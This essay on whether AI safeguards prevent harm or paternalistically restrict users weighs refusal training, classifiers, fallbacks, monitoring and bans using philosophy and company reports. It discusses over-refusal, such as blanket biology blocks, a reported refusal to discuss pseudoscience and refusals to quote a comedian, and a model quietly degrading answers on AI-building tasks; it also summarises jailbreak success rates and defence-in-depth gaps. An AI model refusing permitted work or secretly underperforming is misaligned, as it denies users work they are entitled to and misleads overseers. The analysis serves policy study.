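# Do Today's AI Safeguards Reduce Real Harm or Mainly Restrict Their Users?

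## What AI safeguards are, and when a safeguard is paternalistic

An AI safeguard is any measure that a company or government uses to stop an AI system from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. Some safeguards train the model to refuse certain requests, some are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, and some are rules about who may open an account. The large AI companies use several at once. People disagree about whether these measures prevent much serious harm or mostly hinder users who meant none, and they often argue without separating the question of whether a safeguard works from the question of whose interests it serves.

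A safeguard can be paternalistic only if it restricts users for their own good. Suppose a graduate student asks a chatbot how a certain virus enters human cells, and a filter blocks the question because someone else might use the answer to hurt strangers. Another user, an adult in distress, writes that there is no point in going on, and the chatbot gives the number of a crisis line instead of having a conversation. Only the second response could be paternalistic, because its whole purpose is to protect the user, although people call both responses paternalistic.

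### What happens to a request

A request meets the safeguards in roughly this order. The first is an age or identity check, in which the company asks for a document or estimates the user's age from their behaviour, and opens or closes features accordingly. The second is trained refusal. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on those ratings so that it learns to decline some requests. Next, a classifier, a separate and smaller AI system, reads the request or the answer and flags what it judges dangerous. A flag may lead to a plain refusal or to a fallback, where a less capable model answers instead. Account monitoring is slower. Staff and software search stored conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. Finally, laws can oblige a company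 to run a safeguard or take a model off the market.

Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, had most of these layers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a rival system. Flagged requests went to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Soon after the launch, a US export-control directive made Anthropic temporarily suspend the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Users see a notice when the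 model changes and can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged conversation pauses.

Companies combine safeguards like this because each one sometimes fails. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that skilled attackers with ten attempts got past models' defences about half the time. They also found important gaps in the evidence on what safeguards achieve in real use, partly because models change faster than anyone can test their safeguards under realistic conditions.

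### Harm, risk and uplift

Harm means damage to someone's interests, such as their life, health, money or reputation. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 recorded incidents and calls the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the injury the "chain of harm". She counts a case as AI harm only if the system's behaviour links directly to the injury. A safeguard prevents harm when it breaks a chain that would otherwise have ended in injury.

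Risk is possible future harm, weighted by how likely and how bad it is. Marginal risk is the part that a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, so estimating it requires asking what the same person could have done without the model. Uplift applies this comparison to a particular task and measures how much better people do with the model than with other means. Anthropic uses the word this way when it refers to help towards serious harm that someone could not have found with, say, a search engine. In an invented example, 2 in 100 amateurs can complete a dangerous procedure with a library and a search engine, and 3 in 100 can when they also have a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is 1 in 100, not 3 in 100, because 2 in 100 could have completed the procedure without it.

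Many of the difficulties with safeguards come from dual-use knowledge, which is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier has to judge a question about such a substance mostly by its wording, so it will sometimes block a harmless request (a false positive) and sometimes let a harmful one through (a false negative). A company can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic openly accepted more false positives at Fable 5's launch, when it blocked almost all biology questions, including many it thought very likely benign, because it feared that a single miss could be catastrophic. Two months later it retrained the classifier,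 and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests.

### What makes a restriction paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, by doing Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does this without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

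The hotline reply clearly meets the third condition if the company's only motive is concern for the user, and it usually meets the second. It is harder to decide whether it meets the first, interference with liberty. A crisis number below a full answer withholds nothing, much like the warning on a cigarette packet, which by Dworkin's account does not interfere with the smoker's liberty. A number given *instead of* an answer does withhold something, but a company might reply that it owes nobody a conversation. Dworkin describes a similar case, in which a father distrusts one child's handling of money and leaves that child's share in a sibling's care. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has interfered with.

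That defence is fairly good for one chatbot among many. It gets weaker if every large company adopts the same rule, and it fails if a law imposes the rule on all of them, since the user then has nowhere else to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a narrow sense of "paternalism", which covers only coercion by the state, from a broad sense that also includes institutions and private individuals. Only the broad sense applies to a company's own policies.

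John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case against paternalism. Mill's harm principle holds that society may use force or pressure against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him, though others may argue with him, plead with him or warn him. Dworkin, in an earlier essay also called *Paternalism*, set this beside the opposite opinion of a General Hershey, that a fellow "should be compelled to become better".

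Under Mill's harm principle, only harm to others can justify interference, but it does not always do so. His example is the sale of poisons, which we would now call a dual-use problem. If people bought poison only to commit murder, a ban would be right, but they also buy it for innocent purposes, and any restriction on murderers also restricts the other buyers. Mill accepted warning labels. He objected to requiring a medical certificate in every case, because this would make poison expensive for legitimate buyers and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name, address and stated purpose.

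Today's trusted access programmes, which loosen safeguards for users whose identity and purpose a company has checked, fall somewhere between the register and the certificate that Mill discussed. The two programmes described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* serve vetted security and life-science professionals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

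Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, refined Mill's position by asking how voluntary a choice is. As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, hard paternalism protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices, and Feinberg rejected it as a ground for criminal law. He accepted soft paternalism, which restricts a choice only when it is not voluntary enough because the person is under duress, mistaken about a relevant fact, or too emotional to think clearly. How voluntary a choice must be depends on the stakes, so the standard is higher for an irreversible act than for a trivial one. Arneson thinks the absolute ban on hard paternalism goes too far. He argues that it is "fanaticism" to insist on the ban when the interference is very slight and the good at stake for the person is enormous.

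### Effective and paternalistic are separate questions

Under Dworkin's conditions, X must believe that the restriction will help Y, but X may be wrong. So a safeguard can reduce harm or fail to, whether or not it is paternalistic, as four imaginary cases show.

| | Protects other people | Protects the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Lowers harm** | A bioweapons filter stops someone who could not have found the missing step elsewhere. *Useful, not paternalistic.* | A self-harm rule withholds a method from an adult in crisis, and the crisis passes. *Useful, and still paternalistic.* |
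| **Does not lower harm** | A bioweapons filter turns students away, while the one attacker rewords the request and gets through. *Useless, but not paternalistic.* | A chatbot closes the conversation with a hotline number, and the adult asks another chatbot. *Useless and paternalistic.* |

A critic of a failed bioweapons filter needs evidence about attackers, and arguments about autonomy are irrelevant. Proof that a self-harm rule saves lives would not persuade a follower of Mill that the company was entitled to decide for an adult, but it matters to anyone who, like Arneson, is willing to weigh the benefit against the intrusion. If a rule restricts people for their own good but doesn't benefit them, there is very little reason to keep it.

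Some safeguards around intimate subjects, such as blocks on sexual deepfakes, are not paternalistic. The person who makes a fake nude of a classmate is seldom the one it hurts, and Hoffmann notes that the harm falls overwhelmingly on women and girls. Blocking such images is therefore justified by the ordinary harm principle, which allows restrictions that prevent harm to others, even if the user objects.

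### Three hard cases

A rule that stops a fifteen-year-old from discussing self-harm with a chatbot can meet all three of Dworkin's conditions, yet few people object to it. Mill expressly excluded people below the age of majority from his objection to paternalism, because they need protection "against their own actions" as well as from others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Mill, the burden of proof falls on whoever resists paternalism toward a child, but on whoever defends it toward an adult of sound mind. A company cannot see which users are fifteen, so to protect teenagers it has to check adults too, and some adults who fail the check will get a teenager's version of the product. Dworkin calls paternalism impure when a rule restricts more people than it protects, as an age check almost inevitably does.

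An adult in a suicidal crisis is a more serious test. Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, since he does not want to fall in the river. If the bridge is merely risky, others should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to reflect. Many people in acute crisis seem to fit that exception. Feinberg's version, quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, allows the state to step in when self-harming conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an argument that people would all consent in advance to short interventions against suicide, because they know they are liable to depression.

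All these arguments support a pause. They give much less support to always refusing to discuss the subject with adults, because a chatbot sees only text, which may come from a nurse, a novelist or a bereaved parent. Whether soft paternalism justifies chatbots' current rules depends on how those rules affect people in crisis, which is an empirical question. The company's motive also matters. If it sends the hotline number mainly to avoid a lawsuit, the reply is self-protective rather than paternalistic under Dworkin's third condition.

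The last case is a refusal to discuss a disputed idea. In *The Virtual Mother-in-Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a user complains that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, would break off when a conversation drifted from mainstream science into pseudoscience such as astrology. Claude might still answer the same question in a fresh window, the user says. The writer accepts guardrails against violence and crime but objects to "epistemic paternalism". This is one person's experience. A commenter tried to reproduce it by moving from growing peppers to the chemist Kary Mullis's belief in astrology, but had a perfectly good conversation.

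If such a refusal occurs and its purpose is to keep the user from believing something false, it is paternalistic, and the case for it is poor. Mill wanted absolute freedom of opinion on all subjects, "practical or speculative". Soft paternalism adds little support for refusing, because a chatbot can correct a factual mistake by supplying the facts. A company that instead refuses because it finds the topic degrading is closer to what philosophers call moralism, and one that refuses because it fears bad publicity is protecting itself.

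Mill thought that people should be free to advise whatever others are free to do, but he would not say whether advisers who profit from promoting what society considers an evil should be punished. A chatbot that earned money by reinforcing a user's delusion would raise the same question.

### Three complaints under one word

When users call a safeguard paternalistic, they often mean that it is overbroad or that someone imposed it without asking them. Fable 5's biology filter was overbroad at launch, by Anthropic's own account, but its purpose was to protect third parties. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5 degraded its answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Nobody thought AI engineers needed protection from themselves. They would object that a supplier had made the product worse for them without asking. Anthropic now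 lists a narrow set of such tasks among those that trigger a visible fallback, so users can see what has happened but still have no say in the decision.

Lack of consent is one of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism, which may be why people confuse the complaints. But lack of consent alone does not make a restriction paternalistic, since a lock keeps burglars out without their consent and is not paternalistic.

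The remedies differ too. Better classifiers and trusted access help with overbreadth. Users who want a say in the rules need notice, a way to appeal, and perhaps a public process for setting them. Neither remedy addresses paternalism itself, because even a self-harm filter with no false positives would overrule every adult it correctly identified. A critic who objects on Mill's grounds would want the company to warn those adults and then let them decide.

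## Three views of today's safeguards

Deciding whether a safeguard is paternalistic does not settle whether it is worth having. Most writers on AI lean towards one of three positions on that second question. Some hold that safeguards prevent enough serious harm to justify the inconvenience. Others hold that safeguards mainly burden lawful users, while people with bad intentions go elsewhere. Still others would put most of the protection outside the model, for example by fixing vulnerable software, checking orders for dangerous materials, prosecuting offenders and making institutions harder to disrupt. Hardly anyone holds just one of these positions without qualification, and advocates of each concede a good deal to the others.

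### Safeguards prevent serious harm

The first argument for safeguards is that the newest models add real danger. Anthropic thinks its "Mythos-class" models pose "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". These models include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's reason is that they are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and can also do other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. That makes attacks easier and cheaper.

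The biological evidence is less direct. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use as a delivery vehicle, and checked their predictions against unpublished results. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein software, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The company says the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, but also that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The test therefore shows a worrying skill, but falls far short of showing that an amateur with Fable could make a weapon.

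Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the protections on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out in testing that the models might help someone create biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is much weaker than demonstrating one, but defenders of safeguards think it is reason enough to act when the possible harm is so large.

The argument also depends on there being people who would use a model's dangerous capabilities. Few dispute this for cybercrime, since attackers can make money from it, and Anthropic expects them to work hard to get around its filters. Anthropic also worries about well-resourced groups that want help with very risky biological research. There are probably far fewer of these groups than there are criminals after money, so the case for biology filters has to rest more on how much harm a success would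 cause than on how many people will try.

This view also requires the barriers to work at least partly, though nobody who holds it claims that any single barrier is reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe a strategy called defence-in-depth and illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a harmful request gets through only where the holes line up. The last layer, after the technical ones, is society's own ability to resist and recover from harm.

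Layering safeguards can sharply reduce the number of harmful requests that get through. If a trained refusal, a classifier and account monitoring each miss one harmful request in five, and the misses are independent, only one in 125 gets past all three. But the misses are probably not independent, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model's refusal training may also get past the classifier. If the classifier misses exactly the requests that the model misses, it adds nothing, and one in 25 gets through. An attacker can also keep trying. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that invited the public to attack AI models with specially written inputs and collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. They also see some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building them.

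Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a model for almost any forbidden request, so it aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. If the goal is to slow attackers down, the classifier and the monitoring depend on each other, because a delay helps only if someone uses it to detect the attack.

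Finally, the worst outcomes have to be bad enough to justify many false positives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one missed request has a one-in-ten-million chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is a hundredth of a death, or roughly five months of life if each victim loses 40 years. To catch that request, a filter might block 10,000 harmless ones and delay each person by ten minutes, about 70 days in all. That is less than the expected loss, so the filter is worth having. If the chance is one in a billion instead, the expected loss falls to about a day and a half, and the filter does more harm than good. The argument is valid, but it depends on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of a hundred.

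Defenders can play down the burden on users by pointing out that fallbacks were rare at Fable 5's launch and that users still got an answer when one occurred. They can also argue that the realistic alternative to these safeguards may have been no public Fable at all. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first Mythos-class model only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, and said that a general release would have to wait for stronger safeguards. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise presented strong safeguards as what lets the company offer the model to everyone. By this reasoning, users annoyed by the filters are still better off than they would be without the model. That is fair if Anthropic would otherwise have held the model back, but outsiders have to take its word for that.

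The security researcher Matt Suiche holds that safeguards should be strict at launch and loosen over time. One reason to do this is that a company can relax a filter later but cannot take back a working attack that its model has already written. Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5's biology filter, which it loosened after two months. But when it released Fable 5.1 in September, with stronger hacking skills, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" and kept blocking some benign requests, though fewer than Fable 5 had blocked at launch. If every new model starts with strict safeguards again, and a new model comes out every two or three months, people who need the strongest model may spend much of their time under those safeguards.

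This case depends most on the premise that the guarded model gives wrongdoers something they could not get from an unguarded one. The obvious objection is that wrongdoers will use another model. Defenders reply that even a short head start is worth having. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag by less than a year, and Anthropic used that interval to let cyber defenders look for flaws first, through its Project Glasswing programme. The company also tries to make the lead last by filtering attempts to copy Fable, since a copy might have no safeguards.

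### Safeguards mainly burden lawful users

Critics of safeguards make two separate arguments. The first is that restrictions fail because substitutes exist, and the second is that restricting adults is wrong even when it works. Someone can accept either argument without the other, and evidence against the first does not weaken the second.

In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier bases his argument on the availability of substitutes. He was writing about a government order, not refusals. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked all users until 1 July.

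Schneier thinks the order could not have achieved much, because much of what looks like a model's ability comes from its "harness", the ordinary software that breaks up a job, passes the parts to one or more models, and gives them tools such as web search. Building a better harness does not require an enormous data centre. Schneier reports that a company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the few Anthropic cybersecurity results that outsiders could check. Another group matched Fable's performance by running several cheaper models together. He assumes that other leading companies are at most a few months behind and open models less than a year, so a ban can only "delay the problem for a short while".

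Meanwhile, the restrictions take a tool away from people who obey the rules. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reported that about 100 cybersecurity leaders had asked the US government to reverse the order. They argued that it disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, filled the gap. Filters short of a ban draw similar complaints. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues that guardrails and the downgrading of security questions to weaker models affect much more than security, including how open the whole field will be and whether start-ups and independent researchers can build things for defenders. Two writers for the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, say they "rapidly hit a wall" when they tried Fable on cybersecurity work.

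The argument that safeguards mainly burden lawful users assumes, without saying so, that wrongdoers can switch to substitutes more easily. If substitutes were equally good and equally easy for everyone, lawful users would switch too, and the restriction would hardly burden them. The assumption is plausible in some settings. A hospital's security team may be able to use only software its employer has approved, which may not include a Chinese open-weight model, whereas a criminal gang needs no such approval. But a gang without much technical skill may also find it hard to set up a substitute, and then the restriction does some good.

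Schneier's description of Fable supports that last point. He thinks its main novelty is that users need much less expertise. Experienced developers had been getting creative, persistent work out of AI since the previous year, and Fable "puts it within easy reach of everyone". If that is right, an expert can replace Fable with a small model and a clever harness, but a beginner can't, at least until someone packages the harness for beginners.

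The substitution argument therefore depends on how well the alternatives work for people who would do harm. The main objection is that a delay can be valuable. Schneier replies that it would be if the world used the time to agree on what to do, but that no body exists that could bring about such an agreement. That test seems too strict, because he also reports that organisations with early access to Mythos used it to find and fix many flaws in their own software, which required no global agreement.

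The moral argument does not depend on this evidence. *The case for treating adults as adults*, by the US free speech group FIRE, presents it as a matter of free speech. FIRE was responding to lawsuits over adults who had long conversations with ChatGPT and reported delusions and emotional trauma. In one case, a man became convinced that the chatbot was sentient and later killed himself. FIRE calls these cases tragic and admits that words can harm adults, but it still thinks the lawsuits should fail.

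FIRE argues that a chatbot is a tool for expression, like the printing press or the telegraph, because a person decides what to ask, which answers to keep and what to do with them. It holds that adults are entitled to hear things that may mislead or upset them, since adulthood "presumes the capacity for judgment, including the freedom to err". According to FIRE, this is why American courts have generally rejected claims that a speaker should be held liable for the effect of words on a willing listener's mind, even when the harm was foreseeable. FIRE warns that if courts make an exception for chatbots, companies will have to remove whatever might upset their most vulnerable users, and will in effect treat every adult as if they were on suicide watch.

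FIRE also recalls the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Hundreds of people complained to the government, which took no formal action against Welles or the broadcaster, and the predicted disasters never came. The comparison is not very close, because a radio play is the same for every listener and ends within the hour, while a chatbot can talk with one person for weeks and adapt its answers to what that person says. The lawsuits concern this kind of long conversation, and a delusional man is a poor example of an adult exercising judgement.

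Huddleston, of the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a more practical case, against banning chatbots by law. It responds to a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025 and to similar proposals in several states. Huddleston argues that a ban has to define what it prohibits, and that a legal definition will cover things its drafters never considered. An exemption for education, for example, might protect Khan Academy's tutoring program but not a pupil who uses a general chatbot in the same way. Each exemption also requires officials to decide which products are beneficial enough to allow, and because chatbots produce speech, the officials would be deciding which speech is acceptable.

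Huddleston wants the benefits of chatbots counted as well. They are cheap and available at any hour, and they can describe a room to a blind person or help an autistic person through an argument with a flatmate. Thirty users of the companion app Replika reported that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Huddleston acknowledges that thirty anecdotes do not establish whether chatbots are good or bad on the whole, and her point is that the tragic cases on the other side do not establish it either.

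FIRE and Cato offer little argument against filters that companies adopt voluntarily. Both invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government and does not oblige a company to answer anyone's question. Huddleston even lists companies' own parental controls and safety testing among the better solutions. Companies face a different complaint, that a handful of them now decide what everyone may ask.

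An essay in TIME made this complaint in 2024, about models that are now long out of date. It describes asking ChatGPT and Google's Gemini about Lenny Bruce, an American comedian of the 1950s and 1960s whom the police arrested for obscenity. Both chatbots called him groundbreaking but refused to give examples of his groundbreaking jokes. The essay accepts limits on help with chemical and biological weapons and on sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, but objects to a vaguer idea of harm that a few companies define and users cannot inspect. It concedes that Bruce's routines were easy to find with a search engine, but expresses concern about what happens as companies build the same models into search, email and word processing. Schneier makes a related complaint that companies keep their trade-offs between safety and capability secret and ask the public to trust them.

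The moral argument applies only when the person at risk is a competent adult who has chosen the risk, and in those cases it is strong. It gives no reason to remove a bioweapons filter, since strangers have not consented to an epidemic. Its proponents have two answers to the objection from tragic cases. FIRE argues that courts and lawmakers cannot address every harm, least of all by restricting speech, and that education and debate are better remedies for bad ideas. Huddleston argues that gentler measures should come first, such as parental controls or a rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as chatbots. Huddleston's answer is more useful because education does little for someone who is already delusional, though she herself has doubts about mandatory disclosure.

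### Protection belongs mainly outside the model

People who want protection elsewhere often agree with Schneier about substitutes but conclude that society needs more protection. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect very capable models to remain widely available. If so, one company's refusals cannot be the main defence. They favour a "broad portfolio of defenses", of which making models behave well is only one part. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it "must become central".

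The "quadrant" in Kapoor and colleagues' title comes from a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. They think many heads of AI companies take the power seriously and ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing down AI progress as the main way to stay safe. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both the power and the obstacles seriously, and have founded a non-profit research organisation, STABL, to do so. The idea grew out of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is something like a separate species.

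The next premise is that a model's answer does not hurt anyone by itself. An intruder needs software that its owner has not patched. Someone who wants to build a virus needs DNA, and may have to order it from a company that can screen the order. A fake nude does most of its damage when people share it, and a platform can remove it or a court can punish whoever posted it. Intervening at these steps works whichever model the wrongdoer used, even one with no safeguards, which is the main advantage of this approach over a filter.

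The theoretical argument comes from an essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. It distinguishes harm, which has already happened, from hazard, which is the possibility of future harm. A company can reduce the hazards in its own product without reducing harm, because harm usually comes from several things interacting. The essay's example is Hurricane Katrina, in which nearly 1,400 people died from a combination of the storm, broken levees, crumbling infrastructure and run-down public services. The authorities then built a $14.5 billion flood-control system for New Orleans, but better levees fix only part of that combination. The essay argues that AI harms likewise "are not, or at least not only, in the capabilities of models".

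The essay also argues that AI developers should not manage risk alone, partly because they cannot foresee how people will use their products. For instance, companies trained chatbots to withhold certain content, but the training became less effective in very long conversations. The essay compares this with the car industry, where manufacturers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even if the contract forbids it.

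Developers also lack standing. The essay cites the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who studied how companies set labour and environmental standards. They found that firms lack independence, are weak on questions of value, and represent few people beyond those with an economic stake. Such firms are unlikely to produce rules that serve the public, even when they want to. The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger also found that a company's routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants it to notice.

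The essay therefore recommends that policymakers start with a particular harm and map all the technical and organisational factors that contribute to it. Businesses that put AI to a specific use would assess the risks of that use. Governments would rely less on companies' private judgement and push them to bring in outsiders who understand the harm. Public money would pay for shared tools and research. The essay cites the fight against child sexual abuse material, where institutions with different expertise work together and share infrastructure. This makes companies more accountable and lowers the cost for each of them.

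Safeguards on access and protection outside the model can help or hinder each other. Anthropic gave defenders time to patch their software by restricting Mythos Preview to them. But the cybersecurity leaders who protested against the June order complained that restricting a model had weakened the people who do the patching.

This argument depends on outside defences arriving in time. Kapoor and colleagues themselves believe that people and organisations, not technology, set the pace of social change. If so, the defences will also be slow. A hospital that takes a year to adopt a useful AI tool may take just as long to replace its vulnerable computers, while a criminal can try a new model without anyone's approval.

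Kapoor and colleagues reply that institutions can become faster. In medicine, for example, they agree with sceptics that AI will not quickly cure diseases because clinical trials take years, but they go on to ask how regulators could make testing quicker and more efficient. They also grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", provided that preserving the status quo does not become the goal. This is a reasonable reply, but it brings them close to the defenders of safeguards, who also want to buy time. Bengio and colleagues include resilience as the last layer of their Swiss cheese model, and the Knight essay argues only that testing models is not enough on its own. The two sides disagree largely about where to put additional money and time.

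For some harms, there are also few safeguards outside the model to strengthen. If an adult talks to a chatbot about suicide, there is no software to patch and no order to screen. Friends, doctors and crisis lines can help, but only once somebody contacts them, and until then the chatbot's behaviour matters a great deal.

### Where the views part

The first disagreement is over how much danger current models add. Anthropic believes its latest models have crossed a threshold, while Schneier sees "just another incremental improvement". Both could be right about different users, since a model that adds little to an expert's abilities may add a lot to a beginner's. The added danger therefore depends on who is using the model, for what, and what else they could have used.

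How easily people switch matters just as much, and each of the three positions depends on a different answer. The substitution argument holds only if nearly all the dangerous people a filter blocks carry on elsewhere with little loss. The case for safeguards requires only that a fair number of them give up, lose time or get caught. The case for resilience requires even fewer people, because a few capable attackers with an open-weight model are enough to make outside defences necessary. Filters could stop most amateurs and society would still have to prepare for the rest.

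The views also differ on how much harm a false positive does. Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions are a more serious problem if they affect the same biologists and security researchers every day than if they affect everyone occasionally. Blocking a security researcher can also make other people less safe, if the researcher was about to fix a flaw that threatens them. Defenders of the safeguards who weigh safety against inconvenience tend to leave out this risk.

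Experiments cannot settle whose good should count. FIRE would let a competent adult take risks with their own mind even if a rule would save some lives, and a defender of safeguards could accept every fact in FIRE's account and still disagree. The critics discussed here do not claim a right to endanger strangers, so the dispute is mostly about adults who may harm themselves, and about how sure a company or a court must be that they are not thinking clearly.

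The three camps also differ over who must prove the case, which matters a great deal because the evidence is still thin. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections when they could not rule out a danger. Huddleston would require a government to show that gentler measures are not enough before it bans anything. The Knight essay argues against leaving the proof to the companies.

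## How to test whether a safeguard lowers harm

The three camps disagree partly about facts that better measurement could settle. The number of requests a safeguard blocks is easiest to measure, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the safeguard prevents.

### From a blocked request to a prevented harm

A blocked request becomes a prevented harm only if every link in this chain holds:

1. Someone makes a malicious attempt.
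2. The safeguard blocks it.
3. The person finds no substitute, such as another model, a reworded request or a textbook.
4. The attempt would otherwise have succeeded.
5. Its success would have caused a loss.

In an invented example, a filter blocks 1,000 requests for a fake bank login page. Security trainers, web designers and curious teenagers sent 900 of them, and criminals sent 100. Of the criminals, 80 get the page from another chatbot. The other 20 give up, but spam filters would have caught the emails of 18 of them anyway, so the filter prevents two frauds.

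Block counts can also miss some of the good a safeguard does. A criminal who knows that the company stores conversations may never make a harmful request, so there is nothing to block. If the company bans an account after one bad request, the count doesn't include the later requests that the ban prevented.

The third and fourth links are the hard ones to test because they concern what would have happened without the safeguard. Nobody can observe the same person both blocked and not blocked, so every test of a safeguard needs a comparison, either with other people or with an estimate of the unobserved outcome.

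### The steps of a marginal-risk analysis

One way to build that estimate comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to know the marginal risk of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, compared with closed models and older tools. Their analysis has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a state agency need separate analyses.
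2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before chatbots could write them.
3. Describe the defences that exist without the model, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those risks and defences. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little, and a spam filter may catch a fraudulent email whoever wrote it.
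5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, since defences will change too.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let non-experts make such images on an ordinary laptop or phone. These estimates hold only for the models and defences of their time. The low estimate for software flaws dates from February 2024, and Anthropic now treats its newest models' skill at finding flaws as a reason to restrict them.

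They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. None of those six studies was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk to society, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

The same steps can test a safeguard by comparing a model that has it with the same model without it. The model's marginal risk then limits how much harm its safeguards can prevent, since a filter cannot remove danger that the model never added. The one exception is account monitoring, which might lead the police to someone who would have tried to cause harm even without the model.

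*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers use different baselines for a new model, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each model only has to be about as safe as the last one, total risk can rise unnoticed. Five releases that each increase the existing risk by 10% raise it by about 61% in total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about open-weight models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that including competitors' future models in the baseline is even worse, because each company could then justify acting recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

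That paper also recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Claims about safeguards need absolute terms too, because a filter that halves a tiny risk may do less good than one that cuts a large risk by 5%.

### Weighing the benefit against the cost

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way of trading risks against benefits. For a safeguard, a simple formula can do this:

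*Net benefit = (attempts × share caught × share with no substitute × chance of success × loss) − (false positives × cost of each) − running costs*

The first bracket follows the causal chain. The rest is what the safeguard costs its users and the company.

This example uses invented inputs and ignores running costs. A service has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious sessions, or 9.5 on average, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 10,000. Because malicious sessions are so rare, only about 1 flag in 1,000 is correct, even though the filter classifies 99% of all sessions correctly. If each false positive costs a user $5 worth of time, the filter costs users about $50,000 in total.

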